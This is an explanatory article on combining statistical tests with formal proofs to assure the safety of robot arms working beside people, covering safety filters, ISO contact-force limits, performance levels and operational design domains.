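# Combining statistical safety tests with formal safety guarantees for robots that work near people

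## Why robots near people need both tests and proofs

Some robots share a workbench, a corridor or a room with people instead of standing behind a fence. Most of them today are jointed arms or wheeled platforms. Safety standards for industrial robots allow this in a few forms. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below limits for pain and injury. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, notes that arms built for power and force limiting usually run without a fence, so contact can happen whenever somebody accidentally reaches into the work area.

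Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, cite a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition under which a safe AI system should not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This leaves open which conditions count and how anyone could know that a robot will not cause such a state. Engineers can check this in two ways. They can run the robot many times and count the failures, or they can prove mathematically that a failure is impossible as long as certain assumptions hold.

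### "How often" and "in every case"

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a robot arm shares a bench with one assembler. The arm carries parts from a tray to a fixture, and the assembler sometimes reaches across its path for a screw. The harm to avoid is a blow to the assembler's hand or forearm.

A test team could stage that reach a thousand times with a dummy hand and count how often the arm strikes it. If the count is zero, the team can report with 95% confidence that the arm strikes no more than about three times per thousand reaches. This is a statistical bound, an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The team cannot conclude that the arm never strikes, because an arm that averages three strikes per thousand reaches would still finish the test without one about one time in twenty. Whether the bound is good enough depends on exposure, meaning how often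 and how long people are where the robot could hurt them. If the assembler reaches across 200 times a shift, a robot at that limit would strike about three times every five shifts on average.

The results of the thousand staged reaches also apply to future reaches only as far as those resemble the staged ones, and a tired assembler in a loose sleeve may not resemble the dummy. But the count includes every blow that occurred during the trials, even if it came from a cause nobody had anticipated, such as glare on the camera or a software bug.

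A proof starts from a model. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for robot arms that rests on fairly typical assumptions: the sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and delay, no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, and the motors follow the commanded path to within a known error. Under these assumptions, much of the rest is geometry. If the bench arm needs 0.3 seconds to detect a hand and stop, the hand can move at most 48 centimetres in that time. The arm will therefore stop before the hand reaches it if it reacts while the gap is still larger than 48 centimetres plus an allowance for sensor error and the arm's own movement while braking. This holds for reaches from any direction and at any speed up to the assumed limit, including reaches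 nobody has tested, which no finite number of trials could establish.

But a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in the same 0.3 seconds. An assembler who lunges to catch a falling part may well move that fast, and then the theorem no longer applies. The arm might still miss the hand, but the proof can't guarantee it. Engineers call this an assumption violation. Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person does not actively move into hurtful contact with the robot, which excludes someone who trips and falls onto it. We can only find out how often assemblers lunge or trip by observing them.

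A proof can also leave out the hazard that matters. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm's motion can be proven collision-free and still drag the pitcher off the table. In their view, a passed check shows only that an action satisfied one particular representation of the scene, given the evidence available at that moment. They cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot running CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images and enforces them. The remaining failures occurred because CORE misread the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials is a small sample, but the result fits their argument.

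### The parts of the system

When a person reaches toward the robot, sensors such as cameras or laser scanners detect the hand, and software estimates its position from their signals. Meanwhile, the task controller, which directs the robot's work, generates a proposed command for the next movement. In newer robots the task controller is often a learned policy, a neural network trained on data rather than a program written rule by rule, and nobody has proved it safe. The safety envelope sits between the task controller and the motors. It consists of limits on position, speed or energy within which a proof shows the robot to be safe, and a layer that enforces those limits regardless of the proposed command. The motors and brakes then carry out the resulting command.

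The enforcing layer has several names in the literature, including "safety filter" and "shield". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a check on each proposed command that modifies or replaces unsafe ones. In *SHARP* (2021), any controller may drive the robot until the joint state of robot and person is about to leave a set of states known to be safe. A backup policy then takes over and keeps the state inside that set, even if the person does the worst thing the model allows. This arrangement is attractive because the proof doesn't depend on how the task controller works. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the same reason for the popularity of safety filters, which is that they separate safety from performance.

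The separation is only partial, though. According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that is still feasible, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. The proof therefore still rests on assumptions about the sensors and brakes, but not about how well the task controller performs. A poor task controller makes the bench arm stop often and reduces its output, but if a camera image arrives later than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. Tsai and colleagues add that a faulty task component must have no way of bypassing the safety mechanism.

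Robotics has borrowed the term operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. The standard SAE J3016, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, defines it as the set of operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. For a robot, it is the written set of conditions (people, place, task, environment) under which the robot is meant to operate and for which somebody claims it is safe. At the bench, these might be one trained adult, this bench, these parts, normal lighting, and nobody else within two metres.

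In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for road vehicles, Hawkins says that developers who have written down the conditions must also show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The same applies to the arm. If a colleague walks up to chat, the bench is outside its ODD, and the robot has to detect this and stop or slow down.

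Residual risk is the risk that remains after the envelope and the ODD restrictions are applied. At the bench, it includes the chance that someone lunges for a falling part, that a box hides a hand from the camera, or that a brake has worn below its specification without anyone checking it.

### Why learned controllers made the question pressing

Engineers need less evidence of safety for a robot that repeats one programmed path, because they can inspect the path before anyone comes near it. Many older proofs relied on knowing the path in advance. Thumm and colleagues criticise earlier formal methods for this assumption, which doesn't hold for autonomous robots. Learned controllers also make testing harder, because a thousand safe runs of one motion are weak evidence about a different motion that the policy produces for an unfamiliar object. Tsai and colleagues describe the change as a move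 from asking whether a robot can do a known task safely to asking whether it stays safe in situations that nobody has seen.

Robot makers call traditional industrial robots "deterministic", because they follow fixed rules to a constant result, and humanoids that use AI for many jobs "probabilistic", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026. The labels are a bit loose, since a trained network with fixed weights can return exactly the same output every time it gets the same input. But the inputs are camera images of a changing world, and engineers can't check them all beforehand. The makers have reached much the same design as the researchers. In the same report, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia describes a "safety brain" and a "functional brain", which roughly correspond to the envelope and the task controller, although he wants the two to exchange information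 often and in more depth.

Exposure could also grow quickly. China built more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to a ministry official cited in Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Production figures are a poor proxy for exposure, though, because it depends on how much time robots spend within reach of people. For instance, the American company Agility's humanoids in an auto-parts factory were still working inside a Plexiglas cage at the time of the Journal's report.

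### Three positions

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue for proving that the residual risk lies below a chosen threshold, rather than trying to prove safety in all scenarios or relying on empirical evaluation.

The case for proving safety in all scenarios is strongest where the alternative is a rule of thumb. The industrial standard's reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the contact-force limits even at that speed. Their system checks each short stretch of motion before the arm executes it, and if the check fails, the arm brakes along an already verified path. They say the guarantee covers arbitrary human motion, but that has to mean any motion within the speed limit and the other assumptions.

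He and colleagues object that proofs of this kind don't scale. The computation can grow exponentially, and a proof that has to cover every possibility ends up forbidding much harmless behaviour. *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that provable guarantees work in structured settings but are hard to apply to changing conditions and complex robots. I would state the objection differently for the bench arm, but its parts do need to be considered separately.

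This objection applies mainly to proofs about the neural network itself. For a shield around a bench arm, the proof has to model only a few rigid links and a human body, which is a far smaller problem than analyzing the network. The shield is still too cautious, because an arm that must allow for a person's most dangerous possible reach will often stop for a harmless one.

Supporters of empirical evaluation can reply that robots don't need to be perfect. Strawn and Sokol report that this is the view in test and evaluation at the US Department of Defense. On this view, insisting on near-perfect results would hurt innovation and keep useful systems out of service, and it matters more that operators understand a system and have accurate predictions of its performance. Testers can also evaluate the whole robot as it is, without a model of its internal workings.

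Whether testing is practical depends on the target failure rate. He et al. mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for manipulation robots, which looks more like a reliability target than an injury rate. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 items without a failure, or 50 hours for a robot that handles ten a minute. They also mention the figure for aircraft, one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that with the same confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Simulation is faster, but it can understate the risk wherever the simulated robot or people differ from the real ones.

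He and colleagues accept that some scenarios will end in failure and propose proving that these are rare enough. They use "residual risk" broadly, to mean the failure rate over all scenarios, weighted by likelihood. Their roadmap divides the scenarios into those where formal methods prove that no failure occurs and those where statistical methods bound the failure rate. Developers would then improve the system and lower the threshold for acceptable risk step by step.

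This approach is attractive and close to what a sensible engineer would do anyway, but the proof also depends on assumptions. The statistical bound is valid only if the sampled scenarios match the real ones, or if someone can put a limit on the mismatch, and He and colleagues concede that measuring such errors is still difficult. They would also have developers repeat the verification after every software update. Their paper is a roadmap and doesn't demonstrate the method on a working robot. Mathematics also can't determine what level of risk is acceptable. For automated cars, they cite a crash rate that half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

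In practice the two positions overlap. Hu starts with a safety filter, the classic tool of people who want proofs, but lets the robot learn about the person as it operates. Both this learning and the neural network that approximates the filter can be wrong, so Hu uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to certify the filter with high probability. Hu has demonstrated this in a simulated encounter between a person and a vehicle.

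### The order of the work

Combining tests and proofs works best in a fixed order, because each step depends on an earlier one. Engineers first define the harmful events and set a maximum acceptable rate for them, since without a number nobody can tell when the testing is done. Next they choose the operating conditions and check them at the site, because an assumed limit on hand speed is of little use if visitors run past the bench. They can then build the safety envelope and prove that it holds under assumptions that the site supports.

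After that, the same engineers, or preferably different ones, must look for ways to make the assumptions fail. What they find determines what the statistical tests should sample. Engineers then combine the proof and the test results into a single risk figure. This figure holds for one version of the robot in one set of conditions, so somebody has to keep checking it as the software, parts and people change. A camera-guided arm beside a single worker is about the easiest case to try. Humanoids, homes and public places are harder, and the first difficulty is specifying the operating conditions, since nobody can list in advance who and what will be in the room.

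## Stating what must not happen, and how rarely

Engineers can prove or test the claim that a robot arm is "safe to work beside" only if they specify a harm, a physical limit that should prevent it, the highest rate at which the robot may break that limit, and the confidence level at which the evidence must support that rate. They need the physical limit because a proof can bound a speed or a force, but not an injury such as a bruise.

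In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) say the claim should also specify the users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact the robot may make, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. Their example is a robot working near a premature infant's head. Such a robot would need evidence specific to the infant's vulnerability, since limits measured on adults wouldn't help.

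The harm also needs a threshold. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) sort injuries into five classes. S0 means no visible injury, though it can include passing pain. S1 is a skin cut that needs first aid, S2 a broken bone, S3 an amputation and S4 a death. They argue that contact with a robot should cause no injury beyond S0. The same threshold can apply to the bench arm, so that any injury above S0 to the assembler's hand or forearm counts as harm.

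### Avoiding contact or limiting it

For speed and separation monitoring, the safety claim can specify a minimum distance between the robot and a person. Power and force limiting allows contact, so the claim needs a limit on force, pressure or energy instead.

Avoiding contact altogether can greatly reduce a robot's output. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm doing a pick-and-place task for about four hours, using recorded human movements. Under the conventional separation rule, which assumed the person approached at 1.6 metres per second, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. With a controller that let it swerve off its path, it finished 994. IBF Solutions reports that power and force limiting has become much more important in practice, and losses like these may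 be one reason.

Whichever mode the engineers choose, the claim has to cover the whole application. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications, engineers can validate only an application, not a robot, as collaborative. This makes sense because the same arm might carry a foam block in one application and a sheet of steel in another.

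### From pain thresholds to a speed limit

Most engineers take their contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. The limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured how much slow, sustained pressure caused pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Older recommendations from German accident insurers supplied further reference values.

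However, the Mainz study didn't measure the blow that begins a collision. ISO/TS 15066 therefore distinguishes transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, from quasi-static contact, which lasts longer. It allows at least twice as much force in transient contact because tissue tolerates short loads better. The collision tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used limits of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that. The bench-arm example uses these limits for the hand.

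The force also depends on whether the hand can move away. In free (or "unconstrained") contact the hand recoils, while in clamped (or "constrained") contact it is trapped against something such as the bench. Zanella and colleagues show how to turn a force limit into a speed limit for both cases. They model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. The kinetic energy lost up to then equals the energy stored in the spring, which gives the highest permitted impact speed:

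v_max = F_max × √[(1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k]

Here F_max is the force limit, k the stiffness of the tissue, m_R the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. For a jointed arm, it depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. A clamped hand can't recoil, so the model treats its mass as infinite and the 1/m_H term disappears.

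Suppose the bench arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms and the tissue of the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The standard's effective mass for a hand is 0.6 kilograms, and for a lower arm 2 kilograms. With the 280-newton limit, the formula gives these speeds:

| What the arm hits | Mass that recoils | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| A free hand | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| A free hand that takes the forearm with it | 2.6 kg | 0.8 m/s |
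| A hand clamped against the bench | none | 0.5 m/s |

The permitted speed therefore varies almost threefold with what is behind the hand, for the same arm and force limit. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for not modelling the clamped case explicitly. The specification lowers the force limit for longer contacts but still calculates as if the body part could recoil. For the bench arm, the free-hand calculation with the lower limit of 140 newtons would permit 0.7 metres per second, which is still too fast for a clamped hand.

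The robot's effective mass is also in dispute. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full payload. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load counts as 11 kilograms, which lowers the permitted speed for a clamped hand from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second but hardly changes the permitted speed for a free one. Zanella and colleagues consider this estimate too cautious in many poses and unsafe in others, where the true effective mass is higher. They recommend calculating the mass from the arm's pose and the direction of impact.

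The formula uses the relative speed of the arm and the hand, so a person can exceed the force limit even when the arm is still. If the assembler's hand hits a braked, motionless arm at 1.6 metres per second, the same model gives a force of about 340 newtons. A claim that forbids contact forces above 280 newtons would therefore be false even for an arm that always stops in time. Thumm and colleagues exclude such contacts by assumption. A claim can also exclude them by limiting the arm's own speed at contact.

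### How far to trust the limits

Pain usually begins before injury does, so limits based on pain are probably conservative for most workers. But a sample of healthy adults doesn't represent children or frail people. ISO/TS 15066 also states that the data are limited and that new studies may change the values.

One dispute is about how much more a free hand can tolerate than a clamped one. Thumm and colleagues report that critical skin injuries occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. The experiments they appear to rely on support a more modest claim. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a weighted pendulum into pig feet that hung from a second pendulum and could recoil. They made 720 impacts at up to 2 metres per second with an aluminium wedge, pointed corner and thin sheet.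 The masses and speeds that caused injury were "more than double" those in earlier clamped tests. The researchers advise against comparing the forces because the two studies used different sensors.

"More than double" doesn't rule out a factor of 20, but a claim that relied on such a factor would need its own tests. In free contact at up to 1 metre per second, the pointed corner still cut the skin in 25% of impacts when the pendulum had the mass of a hand and forearm, and in 32% when it had the mass of a whole arm.

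Sharp edges are a bigger problem for the bench. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped the same shapes onto clamped pig claws and chicken drumsticks. Cutting chicken skin took average forces of 78 to 94 newtons, well below both limits for the bench arm. The averages for pig skin ranged from 496 to 1,279 newtons, with a very wide spread. The skin on the back of a human hand is thicker than chicken skin and within the thickness range of pig skin, but heat treatment at slaughter toughens pig skin, so human skin probably cuts at forces between the two.

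Thumm and colleagues conclude from this study that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp objects. This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it for people. It is also slightly unfair to the standard, whose limits are meant for blunt contact over at least a square centimetre. An edge touches a much smaller area, and the force a pressure limit permits shrinks in proportion to the area. Either way, nobody should use the 280-newton limit for an arm carrying a part with an exposed edge.

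Robots are less likely to injure people at lower speeds. In a trial with a real robot arm, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues drove a screwdriver tip at 0.1 metres per second and the edge of a circuit board at 0.2 metres per second into pig claws held against a wall. In 29 contacts they found imprints but no cuts. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true cut rate could still be as high as about 10%. Glancing blows seem less dangerous than direct ones. In the 2026 tests on free pig feet, Kirschner and colleagues counted 27 skin cuts at an impact angle of 45 degrees and 80 at 70 degrees, so tests with perpendicular impacts are the cautious choice.

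The spring model also helps assess the objection by Thumm and colleagues that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even in the reduced-speed mode. At 0.25 metres per second, the force on a clamped hand reaches 280 newtons once the robot's effective mass is about 17 kilograms. The 4-kilogram bench arm would stay just under 140 newtons. If the hand is free, even an extremely heavy robot would produce only about 53 newtons. The objection is therefore sound for heavy robots near hard surfaces, but much weaker for light arms or in open space.

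### What a performance level means

A correct speed limit is useless if the hardware that enforces it fails. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety functions of machines by their reliability. A safety function covers the whole chain from detection to response, for example a scanner that detects a hand, the logic that triggers a stop, and the brake that halts the arm. The grades are called performance levels and run from a, the lowest, to e.

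Each level covers a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d runs from one in ten million to one in a million. At the worse end of that range, a function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. Across the full range, a thousand benches each working 2,000 hours a year would have between one dangerous failure every five years and two a year.

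A dangerous failure in this sense means that the safety function would not work if somebody needed it. Whether the failure leads to an injury depends on exposure and on whether somebody notices the fault first.

Tests can't practically demonstrate rates this low, so engineers calculate PFH_D from component failure rates, the architecture and the diagnostics. In an ELE Times example with a target below five failures in ten million hours, a single-channel design needs parts with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and diagnostics that detect 90% of dangerous failures. With two redundant channels, 43 years and 60% are enough.

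A good PFH_D is not enough to reach the level. The architecture and diagnostics must meet their own requirements, and the developers must control systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification, software or installation. If a technician enters too short a stopping distance, the arm will stop too late every time, however reliable its brakes are. A camera system may fail to recognise a gloved hand even when none of its parts are broken. PFH_D covers neither case, but testing the complete robot can help reveal such faults.

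The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part for robot manufacturers, makes these requirements more explicit. It requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, according to IDEC. IBF Solutions reports that the less hazardous class usually needs only level b, while the large majority of industrial robots must meet the usual, stricter requirements.

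### What standards and law require

ISO 10218:2025 is voluntary, but it can carry legal weight in the European Union. The Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2025), includes an annex that links the standard to the 2006 Machinery Directive. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites the standard under that directive, a robot application that follows the relevant clauses is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Integrators should check that the citation has appeared before relying on this presumption.

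The link will also need renewing, because the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027 and a citation under the old law doesn't automatically count under the new one. Makers of robots with learned controllers also have to consider the EU's AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force that month, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The postponement doesn't relax machinery law, so a manufacturer must still justify the safety of a robot arm it sells in 2027.

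Work was under way to adopt the new ISO 10218 as R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. The standard excludes applications that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025), so a safety claim that is adequate at a factory bench doesn't automatically apply to the same robot in a shop or a home.

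### The claim for the bench arm

A supplier might write: "The arm is a collaborative robot with level d safety functions and will not injure the assembler." This is a bad claim. It leaves out the parts the robot carries and who is at the bench. Level d covers failures of the safety functions but not a badly chosen speed limit, and no amount of testing could show that the arm will never injure the assembler.

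A better version is longer:

> One trained adult works at this bench with the listed parts, none of which has an exposed edge or point, and nobody else is within two metres. The robot arm's effective mass stays below 4 kilograms. Harm means any injury to the hand or forearm worse than passing pain. To prevent it, the robot arm must not touch the hand or forearm while moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and must not press on either with more than 140 newtons after the first half second of contact. The robot arm may breach these limits at most once per 100,000 hours of shared operation, and the evidence must support this rate with 95% confidence.

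The speed limit assumes a clamped hand, so the claim doesn't depend on judging whether the assembler could have pulled away. The claim doesn't cover a hand that swings hard into the robot arm, and the employer would have to deal with that separately, for instance by padding the arm.

No standard gives the figure of 100,000 hours. The employer has to choose and defend it, preferably after asking the assembler. One breach per 100,000 hours is one in 50 years of single-shift work, or one in 2.5 million reaches at 200 per shift. Showing this rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a breach, or 34 years of running day and night.

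If the arm relies on one level d safety function, and each dangerous failure leads to a single breach, hardware failures use up at most a tenth of the allowance. If it relies on several such functions, their failure rates add up. The rest of the allowance has to cover all other causes of a breach, whose frequency depends mostly on the workplace and the people in it.

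## Choosing and vetting the operating conditions

The claim for the bench arm holds only while one trained adult works there with the listed parts and nobody else is within two metres. An operational design domain (ODD) reduces risk only if somebody checks that its conditions are true at the site and notices when they stop being true. If the supplier only prints the conditions in the manual, they are a disclaimer, useful mainly after an accident, when the supplier could point out that visitors weren't allowed.

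Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, argue that every piece of software has an ODD as a result of its design, whether or not anyone has defined it. If the developers trained the bench camera's network only on bare hands, gloved hands may be outside its ODD even if the manual never mentions gloves.

A test result means little without the operating conditions it applies to, such as the place and time. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an automated car that drives one mile through the Manhattan crowds at 6 p.m. without an accident. This shows, with 90% confidence, a fatality rate of at most 0.9 per mile. Driving a mile without an accident on the same streets at 3 a.m., with nobody around, gives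 the same figure.

### Writing the conditions down

In the road-vehicle standard SAE J3016, an operational design domain (ODD) consists of operating conditions, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can interpret the same ODD differently.

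Shakeri's formal version starts with attributes, such as road type or the presence of pedestrians, and the set of values each can take. The operational domain (OD) contains every combination of these values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here Dᵢ is the set of possible values of attribute i. A specification then makes statements about the attributes, and the ODD contains the combinations that satisfy it:

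ODD = {x ∈ OD : x satisfies the specification}

In Shakeri's example, a vehicle may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Sensors measure the current value of each attribute, and software checks the three conditions. If any of them is not met, the vehicle is outside its ODD.

A specification can also forbid combinations of conditions, which a list of separate limits can't do. For the bench, the employer could allow parts heavier than 1 kilogram and speeds above 0.3 metres per second, but not both at once.

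Engineers should treat each omission from the ODD as part of the safety claim. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that doesn't mention an attribute allows all its values. If the bench's ODD doesn't mention gloves, the claim covers bare hands, thin latex and thick leather. Forbidding everything unlisted would be unworkable, because nobody can list every shirt colour.

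Each stated condition also needs a method of measurement. Shakeri asks whether an object on the road should count as a point or have a radius. At the bench, "nobody within two metres" could refer to a visitor's chest or outstretched fingertips, which can be more than half a metre apart. How long a condition may be violated is also an open question. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, note that J3016 tolerates brief operation outside the ODD after a sudden change such as bad weather. A proof does not cover even brief operation outside its conditions, which matters because a hand can reach the robot's arm within a second.

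In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues write the ODD in a configuration language so that developers and assessors can trace the same conditions through design, testing and approval. Their example is automotive, but they expect the approach to work elsewhere. Writing the ODD this way should prevent contradictions between documents, but it does not correct badly chosen conditions.

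Some operating conditions come from rules instead of physical limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours because of hospital policy. In that framework, if the robot leaves its operational design domain (ODD), every guarantee that depends on the ODD becomes invalid, however capable the robot is.

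### Securing each assumption

A good way to draft an ODD is to list the assumptions behind the proof and the tests, then ask what would keep each one true at this site. The table does this for a robot arm or a small mobile robot.

| What the proof or test assumes | Restriction | Check at the site | Watch in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands approach at no more than 2.0 m/s, walking people at no more than 1.6 m/s | No running; trays that keep parts from falling | Film several shifts and measure the fastest movements | Camera that estimates speed |
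| People resemble those behind the force limits and tests | Trained adults only | Training records, body sizes, access to the room | Badge or login |
| The system can track everyone present | Maximum number of people near the robot | Count workers and passers-by | Scanner or camera around the area |
| Sensors locate a hand with known error and delay | Light within a set range; no objects blocking the view | Move a test hand through the whole area in the best and worst light | Light sensor; camera self-check |
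| Engineers know every surface that could trap a hand | Fixed furniture; no loose boxes or trolleys | Measure gaps and contact forces at each surface | Inspection at the start of each shift |
| Tool and load have a known mass and shape | Listed tools and parts | Weigh and inspect each one | Load sensor; tool recognition |
| Nobody slips, and a mobile robot brakes as modelled | Dry, level floor | Measure slope and grip; run braking tests | Inspection; wheel-slip detection |
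| A stopped robot is safe | No tasks in which a stop creates a new hazard | Stop the robot throughout the task and examine the result | Brake tests; alarm after a stop with contact |

The speed limits come from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the machine-safety company Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's values as 2.0 metres per second for arms and hands and 1.6 for walking. Engineers may use the lower speed if the higher one gives a distance above 500 millimetres, but the distance must then be at least 500 millimetres. The proof by Thumm and colleagues uses 1.6 metres per second for every body part, based on the 2010 edition. At a bench, where the nearest body part is usually a hand, 2.0 is the better choice, although the robot arm then has to react earlier.

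According to ISO (2024), practical experience supports these values, but the standard doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and other kinds of approach can be faster. A proof that uses these values doesn't cover those movements either, so the ODD has to rule out people running past the bench. Ordinary equipment may not detect running. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports that speed and separation monitoring typically detects which of three distance zones a person is in, but not how fast the person is moving.

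Instructions can't prevent involuntary movements either. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), experimenters kept participants busy with a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved toward them. Participants didn't expect the first approach. The arm moved at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and 0.55 to 1 in another. An employer could run a similar trial to measure how fast people at the site jerk their hands when the arm surprises them.

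The condition "trained adults" also leaves body size unspecified. Thumm and colleagues use body dimensions that 95% of people don't exceed, and they assume that someone tells the system when an unusually large person works beside the robot. Size matters because their shield treats a gap between the robot arm and a surface as safe from trapping if the gap is wider than the body part. About one worker in 20 will have a thicker forearm than the shield assumes, and that forearm could get stuck in a gap the shield treats as safe.

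A condition on the number of people present is easy to break. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) predict a person's movements from two camera images. Their method assumes that exactly one person is present throughout each period of observation and prediction, and they defer the case of people entering or leaving to future work. An assembler would break this condition both by leaving for lunch and by coming back.

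Shiny surfaces can prevent a camera from measuring depth even in good light. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) recorded where people stood around two factory robots. Where the camera returned no valid depth, for instance at edges or on reflective surfaces, their software used a value from a neighbouring pixel. This substitution is fine for statistics about where people stand, but hard to defend in a system that must locate a fingertip beside a polished fixture.

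To rule out trapping, Thumm and colleagues also need a map of every fixed object against which the robot could clamp a person. The map won't include a trolley that somebody parks beside the bench. In the clamping tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, the safe speed of one arm varied between 0.2 and 0.3 metres per second, depending on the place in the workspace and the robot's settings. The 0.5 metres per second calculated for the bench arm therefore needs to be confirmed at each surface that could trap a hand.

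Even a simple tool change can alter a robot's mass, shape and reach. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists reusing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits as one of the main difficulties in safety assurance. Naming the permitted tools and parts in the ODD at least makes such a change visible.

Thumm and colleagues treat a fully stopped arm as safe, in line with the standard for speed and separation monitoring. This is reasonable for many arms, but an arm that stops while pinning a person's hand against a fixture may keep it pinned, and a mobile robot that stops in a doorway can block an emergency exit. Brettin and colleagues examined the same problem for remotely driven vehicles. Their earlier simulations showed that a vehicle that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line could create an unacceptable risk of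 a rear-end collision. They propose limiting the ODD to conditions in which the vehicle can still reach a state of acceptably low risk. For a robot, this means excluding any task in which stopping would be dangerous, or designing a response other than stopping.

### Four tests for a condition

An operational design domain (ODD) is vetted when each of its conditions passes four tests and the robot has a defined response if a condition fails. These tests are a working rule that no standard requires.

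The first is whether somebody can measure the condition. "Good lighting" fails, while "at least 500 lux on the bench top" passes.

The employer must also be able to enforce or monitor each operating condition. Bolts keep a fixture in place, and a scanner can detect a visitor, but a warning sign does neither. *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from the New South Wales workplace regulator SafeWork NSW, includes a yes-or-no checklist for this kind of site visit. Users tick "No" even when a question doesn't apply, and any "No" calls for a risk assessment. This is suitably cautious, but the answers only describe the site on the day of the visit.

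Each condition must also match an assumption in the safety argument. For instance, a temperature range belongs in the bench's ODD only if the brakes or sensors depend on temperature. Surplus conditions cause extra stops and encourage staff to ignore the list. Comparing the conditions with the assumptions can also reveal an assumption that no condition protects, which is a worse problem.

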